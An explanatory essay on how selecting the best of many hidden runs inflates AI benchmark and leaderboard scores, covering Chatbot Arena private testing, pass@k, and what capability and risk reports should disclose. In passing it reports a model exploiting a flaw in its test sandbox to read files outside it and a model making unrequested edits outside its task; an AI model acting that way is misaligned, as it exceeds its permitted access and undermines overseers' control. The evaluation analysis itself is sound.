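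The proof behind RULER assumes a fixed set of models, tasks drawn independently from one source, and groups of models with exactly equal ability and clear gaps between the groups. Under these assumptions, the correction becomes accurate as the number of tasks grows and each sample becomes a negligible share of them. A sample of 268 out of 500 is not negligible, and sample size affects the result. With samples of 12 tasks, the adjustment for first place on SWE-bench Verified is 1.91 points instead of 1.12. Among the settings the researchers compared, the default gave the smallest adjustment on every benchmark, so it is a cautious estimate when the leaders are close.

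Tasks from the same repository may not be independent either. When the researchers let all the tasks in a repository vary together, the adjustment on SWE-bench Verified hardly changed, at 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. Part of that shrinkage may be because this version of the test used the noise level of the full benchmark instead of the higher level of a smaller sample.

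RULER can't account for versions that a developer tested and left out. Suppose a developer runs eight equally good versions of an agent on SWE-bench Verified and submits the one with the highest score, without disclosing the other seven runs. If the versions' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the submitted score will be about 1.3 points too high on average, even before anyone compares it with other developers' entries.

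### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by public vote, and its operator does know how many versions each developer tests. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or for a tie. A statistical model named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry then converts the votes into ratings. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, the chance that a voter prefers A is

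1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64 percent of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4 percent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined how developers used the site before releasing a model. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 pairs of answers and asked the models which company had made them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that read images had another 16 from Meta. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. The paper's later NeurIPS abstract no longer names Meta, but mentions one provider that tested 27 private versions before one model went public in second place.

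Singh and colleagues argue that a few favoured companies could test many versions and reveal only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the charge of favouritism in its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Singh and colleagues say they learned of this private testing only in discussions with LMArena in late 2024, and they found no private models from academic labs.

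Equal access would make the competition fairer, but it would not remove the winner's curse. Developers who tested the most versions would still tend to have the most inflated scores.

### Why the simulations disagree

The two sides published very different estimates of how much private testing raises a score, and the estimate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* also changed between versions.

- The original chart showed a gain of 100 points from testing 20 versions, according to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in LMArena's defence. The note objects that the researchers had drawn the scores directly from a bell curve without simulating any votes. The size of the gain therefore depended entirely on how wide they had made the curve.
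- In the revised paper of May 2025, Singh and colleagues simulated votes and reported a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. A summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points from only ten versions. The two figures can't describe the same curve, since testing more versions can't lower the expected top score.
- The text of Singh and colleagues' conference slides gives no figure for the gain.
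- LMArena simulated identical submissions and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The 50-point estimate from Singh and colleagues includes the benefit of finding a better version, because the versions they describe differ in true skill. LMArena's estimate of 11 points is entirely overstatement, since its versions were identical.

The two figures are compatible. If the best of 20 versions scores 50 points above the average, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 11 points, which is typical for a new model with about 1,000 votes. Then, by the reliability ratio, about 8 of the 50 points are overstatement and the other 42 are real improvement.

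Singh and colleagues' mathematical proof has the same limitation. They prove that the best of several scores is higher on average than a typical version's score. That would be true even if every score were perfectly accurate, as long as the versions differed.

A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. The table below shows the expected overstatement, in rating points, when a developer tests equally good versions and publishes the highest score. The calculation assumes evenly matched opponents with accurately known ratings and no tied votes. Each version receives its own votes, so the errors in the scores are nearly independent.

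| Votes per version | 2 versions | 10 versions | 27 versions | 50 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

For 50 versions and 3,000 votes, the overstatement is 14 points, close to LMArena's 11. Tied votes would lower it. But it is nearly twice as large with 1,000 votes, so LMArena's example is fairly favourable.

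### One model submitted twice

Singh and colleagues also experimented on the real leaderboard in March 2025 by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with confidence intervals of about ±21 points, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena objected that the original paper had left out the confidence intervals, which the revised version includes. It also argued that the intervals overlap and that the difference is within the expected noise. This is correct, because with intervals this wide, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about 27 percent of the time.

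Selection can inflate a published rating even when the two intervals overlap. Everyone agrees that the two copies are equally good, so a developer who publishes the higher rating benefits from noise. Picking the higher of two such ratings overstates a model by about 6 points on average. A single pair can show that ratings vary, but it is too little evidence to measure the bias.

In a second test, the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. The versions were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so at least part of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions, but the experiment can't show how much.

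A few points can matter when the leading models are close. Huang, Shen and colleagues found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings* that removing 0.003 percent of the votes can change which model comes first. Chatbot Arena's official ranks reduce this problem because models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a rank. But those intervals don't correct for versions that a developer tested and withheld.

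### A better version with an inflated score

LMArena is right that helping developers find their best model is good, but it overstates its case in arguing that any substantial rise in a rating has to come from a better model.

Suppose a developer tests 27 versions whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 1,000 votes for each version, the winner's rating will be about 37 points above the average version's. About 24 of those points are real improvement and 13 are overstatement. With 3,000 votes each, the real improvement rises to 28 points and the overstatement falls to 5. The developer is right to publish the winner in both cases, but its rating is still too high. If all the versions were equally good, the winner would still be expected to lead the average by 22 points with 1,000 votes each, entirely through luck.

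This also affects how to read another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, in which a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its developer tests several versions and the rival submits only one. If the chosen version really is better than the rival's entry, it deserves the higher rank, but the comparison is still unfair to the rival, who might have had an even better version to submit.

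A real improvement on Chatbot Arena may still be narrow, because a developer who picks the version that voters like best is selecting for the tastes and questions of the people who use that site. Private testing also gives the developer data on those questions. When Cohere went from one version on the site to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

To see how useful such data could be, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it. They then used a language model to judge each copy's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

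| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard without improving general knowledge. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an automated judge, so the experiment does not show that the same data would raise a rating from human voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment is still good evidence that a model can improve on this kind of prompt without improving more broadly. New votes from the same site would not show whether a model had improved broadly or only on these prompts.

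### What new votes can correct

LMArena says that the overstatement caused by luck quickly disappears because the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release. How quickly depends on whether the old votes stay in the calculation. If they do, the new votes only dilute the overstatement. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions with 2,000 votes each, and the winner's score starts out 16 points too high. It will still be about 8 points too high after 2,000 new votes, and about 1.6 points too high after 18,000 new votes.

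A rating based only on votes cast after the developer chose a version would be free of this bias from the start, like a score on a held-out test. With 2,000 new votes, its standard error would be about 8 points. The developer would still get the full benefit of having chosen a better version.

In its 2025 reply, LMArena said its existing rules already allowed any developer to test several versions before release and limited the leaderboard to publicly available models. Readers therefore never see the scores of the rejected versions. LMArena also announced preliminary plans to state more explicitly that developers may test several versions, and to mark which models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the leaderboard would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

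The label would warn readers about only the most extreme cases, because its threshold is high. With ten equally good versions and 2,000 votes each, the winner's rating would be about 12 points too high but carry no label. The plan also counts only models tested in parallel, so a developer could avoid the label by testing many versions in smaller groups. The reply was still on the site, now called Arena, in August 2026, but it describes preliminary plans and doesn't show which of them became rules.

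Singh and colleagues recommend stricter measures, asking the site to publish every tested version's score permanently and to limit each developer to a small number of private versions, for example three at a time. Limiting a developer to three versions in total instead of 27 would cut both the overstatement in its rating and the real improvement from selection by more than half. Publishing all the scores would preserve that improvement. It would not lower the winner's rating, but it would show readers how many versions the developer had tried and how close the others came, which they need to know to judge how much of the lead was luck.

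## What a capability claim needs from the number behind it

Developers may claim that a model can solve a problem, that it usually does, that it is better than another model, or that it poses little risk. Sometimes the results behind these claims are selected from a hidden number of attempts, and how much this matters depends on the claim. A model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts has shown that it can solve the problem, but not that it usually does.

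### "It can be done at least once"

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

A proof is no less valid because 10,000 agents searched for it. Extra attempts did harm in best-of-n sampling because an imperfect proxy let some wrong answers through. OpenAI used Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, which Scientific American notes all but guarantees a correct proof. With an exact checker, more attempts only raise the chance of finding a correct answer.

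Some results need no special software. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, and a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that a map can always be reversed if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. In July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable led to this counterexample:

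F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output does not determine the input. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was very unlikely to find such a map, because about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must all be zero. Checking the map, however, takes only a brief calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also confirmed the counterexample with a second proof checker, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

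An exact check supports only the statement the software checked. OpenAI's agents proved that infinite speeds can arise when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, so their proof doesn't settle what happens without such a force. The check also doesn't show that a system worked unaided. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was using the same method on a related problem, has asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from drafts he put into the company's coding tool. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw his work before he released it.

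One success is also weak evidence of how often or how cheaply a system could repeat it. The agents ran for a combined total of about 100 years, and OpenAI estimated that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and worked as one large system, so the result doesn't imply that each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If a developer tries fifty open problems and announces the one it solves, the solution is real, but readers who take it as typical will expect too much.

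The same logic applies to unwanted behaviour, because one confirmed case is enough to show that it can happen, however many runs were uneventful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published when they were released, reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files outside it.

### "It usually succeeds"

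A claim about a model's success rate needs an average over all attempts. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks that agents do by typing commands, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 55.8 percent of attempts, with 15 attempts per task. If it had the same chance on every task, the score from a single run through the benchmark would have a standard deviation of 6.1 points. A developer who reported the best of five such runs would overstate the success rate by about 7 points on average. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the runs more alike and the overstatement smaller.

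A developer can also make a low success rate look high without discarding any runs. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 2 of 20 attempts, or 10 percent. Its *pass@10*, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct, comes out at 76 percent. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use the standard formula, which they credit to earlier work by Chen and others. If c of N attempts are correct,

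pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. In the example, 24 percent of the groups of ten contain neither correct answer.

The shortcut of putting the 10 percent rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 65 percent, which would be right if the true rate were known to be exactly 10 percent. But 20 attempts only estimate that rate. If the true rate is 10 percent, the shortcut averages 57 percent over many sets of 20 attempts, while the standard formula averages the correct 65 percent. Its estimates for single questions are still noisy, so researchers average them over a whole benchmark.

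Pass@k is therefore an unbiased estimate of the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. It misleads when readers take it for the success rate of one attempt, or forget that someone has to recognise the correct answer. Brown and colleagues gave a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 128 mathematics problems and up to 10,000 attempts at each. At least one attempt was correct for 98.4 percent of the problems, but when a majority vote or a reward model picked one answer per problem, at most 41.4 percent of the chosen answers were correct. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised pass@k by more than 15 percentage points and the accuracy of the chosen answers by less than one.

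With enough attempts, even guessing gives a high pass@k. A program that picks whole numbers between 0 and 999 at random will almost certainly hit any particular answer within 10,000 tries, but nobody could use it to solve a problem, because picking out the correct guess would require already knowing the answer. When an exact checker is available, a user can get the success rate that pass@k measures by generating k attempts and checking each one.

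#### Ceiling and floor

Many uses require a model to succeed every time. The chance that all k attempts are correct, often written pass^k, can be estimated similarly, as (c choose k) / (N choose k). The table shows how much the measures can differ for one question with 20 recorded attempts.

| Correct attempts out of 20 | Success per attempt | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
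| 2 | 10% | 37% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 96% | 4% |
| 16 | 80% | 100% | 38% |
| 19 | 95% | 100% | 80% |

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They reached 100 percent when one success in repeated tries was enough (the ceiling), but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants (the floor). Across all 18 models, the gap between the ceiling and the floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

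A single-try score doesn't show this gap. A model that always fails the same 3 percent of questions scores 97 percent, and so does one that has a 3 percent chance of failing each question. But the second model gets four tries in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The leading models' perfect ceiling suggests that they mostly failed inconsistently, like the second model.

The floor of 85.8 percent doesn't apply to easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so the same models should do somewhat better on the same questions when they try again. The researchers also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. Their test is good for finding unreliable behaviour, but a user can't learn from it how often to expect that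 behaviour.

### "This model is better than that one"

A fair comparison gives both sides the same opportunity to search. Suppose teams can set up two agents, A and B, in many ways. The true performance of A's setups averages 70 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and B's averages 68 percent with a standard deviation of 4 points. The table shows the true performance of the best setup, assuming the tests are accurate enough to identify it.

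| Setups tried | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| 16 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| 100 | 75.0 | 78.0 |

A is better for someone who will try only one setup, and B is better for someone who will try sixteen. If B's developer tries 100 setups and compares the best with a single setup of A, the reported lead is 8 points, although B never leads by more than 3 in any row of the table. All the scores are accurate, so there is no winner's curse, and a held-out test would confirm the 8-point lead even though the comparison is unfair.

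Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed in 2019 that researchers report such results as a curve, with the expected best performance plotted against the budget for trying settings. Researchers can run the search once, then apply the counting formula given earlier for best-of-n sampling to its N results to calculate the expected best of any smaller number. Pass@k is the same kind of curve for answers that are either right or wrong. The curve should show performance on held-out items, because otherwise part of its rise would be luck.

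The number of tries isn't the only possible budget. Brown and colleagues compared three models of 2024 on 300 software issues, using the same agent software:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

With one attempt, DeepSeek's model solved only 15.9 percent of issues, the lowest rate of the three models. It solved the most for the same money, but its five-attempt figure counts an issue as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests. A programmer with a new bug may not have tests that can identify the right attempt.

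Newer models also let the user choose how much effort to spend on reasoning, and the ranking can depend on that choice. On FrontierCode, a test of 150 programming tasks, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored slightly above its predecessor, Fable 5, at low and medium effort but below it at the three higher levels. At higher effort, Fable 5.1 more often made small changes outside the task, which the benchmark counts as failures. On the larger version of the test, Fable 5's best score was 64.9 percent and Fable 5.1's was 63.6. Fable 5.1 was cheaper at every level, by about half at the lower three. The card plots score against cost for all the levels, so readers can compare the models at the same price.

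Even when models run at equal effort, a benchmark score measures a model together with its scaffold. In the comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex. The company Proximal used its own scaffold for every model on FrontierSWE, a set of 34 very long engineering tasks, with maximum effort and five attempts per task. This makes the conditions more equal, although a shared scaffold can still suit one model better than another.

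### "The risk is low"

Selecting the version of a model with the lowest measured failure rate makes it look safer than it is. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which gives a harmful answer to 2 percent of prompts. The developer tests each version on 500 prompts, so a typical version fails 10 times. The version with the fewest failures will have 4.7 failures on average, a measured rate of about 0.9 percent. If that version is released and answers a million similar prompts, it will fail about 20,000 times instead of the 9,300 predicted from its test result.

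Choosing the version with the fewest failures is still sensible, but the developer should test it on fresh prompts before stating a failure rate. Even if it fails on none of 500 fresh prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

#### When searching for the highest score is right

Some safety evaluations test what a determined attacker could do with a model. In these, evaluators should try many prompts and scaffolds, make many attempts, and look at the strongest result, because an attacker would do the same. Pass@k can also be the right measure. If an attack works in 1 percent of attempts and the attacker can tell when it has worked, 100 independent attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

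When evaluators test whether a model is below a danger threshold, the winner's curse makes their estimate more cautious. If the best of many noisy results is still well below the threshold, luck can't be the reason it looks low. The main worry is that the evaluators didn't search hard enough. An attacker may have more time, better tools or a cleverer prompt, so the evaluators' highest score can be below what the model is capable of, even though it is an overestimate for the setup that produced it.

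Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. For some of its tests on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model trained without the usual safeguards, and even that version occasionally refused. Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The high ratings matter more than the average for estimating the upper limit of the model's capability, since the third expert may have failed to get useful answers. Anthropic accordingly reports that no expert has yet given any of its models the top rating.

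The measured maximum can also exceed a threshold by luck. On one automated virology task, the model scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80. Anthropic treats the model as possibly having the capability and applies the corresponding safeguards. This is reasonable when a missed danger would do more harm than an unnecessary precaution, but the same score wouldn't justify a developer advertising the model as reliable at virology.

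### What a report should disclose

The four claims need different numbers, and readers need different facts to judge them.

| Claim | Number that supports it | Facts to disclose with it |
|---|---|---|
| It can be done at least once | One success that passed an exact check | The statement checked, the total cost, any human help, and how many problems the developer tried |
| It usually succeeds | The average over all attempts, and the share of tasks solved every time | Attempts per task, and how the developer combined them |
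| A is better than B | Performance of both at the same budget, on items that chose neither | The scaffold, effort and number of setups tried for each |
| The risk is low | A fresh test of the released version, or the strongest result of a thorough search | How many versions the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and how hard evaluators searched |

Anthropic's September 2026 card gives many of these facts, though one company's document can't show what the whole industry does. Its standard configuration uses maximum effort, default sampling settings and an average over five attempts, with exceptions noted in the card. Using one configuration for most benchmarks limits the developer's freedom to pick the best one for each. In the company's June card for Fable 5, a correction changed the model's best effort level on one benchmark from "max" to "high", which shows why the setting needs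 to be stated. A developer who reports the best result from several effort levels is selecting among results, even if it tested only one model.

The report should also state which system produced the answers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards and scored 60.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with Fable's 55.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a harder problem for outside testers of the earlier Fable 5. When a safeguard flagged a request in Claude Code, an older model answered instead, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Testers had to decide whether to include those answers to measure what a customer gets, or exclude them to measure the model itself.

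Changes to a test should be reported just as openly. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, Anthropic left out 34 of 200 tasks because the original programs scored below 90 percent on the tests. That rule doesn't depend on how any model performed, so it can't favour a model that got lucky. Anthropic also reviewed failed attempts on another programming benchmark, DeepSWE, and found valid solutions that the tests had rejected. A review of failures alone can only turn up reasons to raise the score, so a fair audit would also look for wrong solutions among the passes. On FrontierCode, Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced unwanted edits, but it reported scores from runs without it.

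A capability claim should also explain which sources of uncertainty its error bars include. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3.5 to 4.5 points on a related science benchmark with about as many tasks and attempts. It explains that models solve most of the science tasks either nearly always or almost never, so the main uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test. But the Terminal-Bench figures match the simple formula that treats every attempt as independent, which for Fable 5.1 gives √(0.558 × 0.442/990), or 1.6 points. They probably leave out the uncertainty from which 66 tasks are in the benchmark, which more attempts at the same tasks can't reduce.

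Averaging over attempts doesn't correct for an undisclosed search either. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good scaffolds on those 66 tasks, runs each five times and reports the highest average. If every attempt has a 56 percent chance of success, the reported score would be about 4 percentage points too high. New runs of the winning scaffold would remove that bias, but only new tasks could show whether the scaffold also works well on tasks outside these 66.
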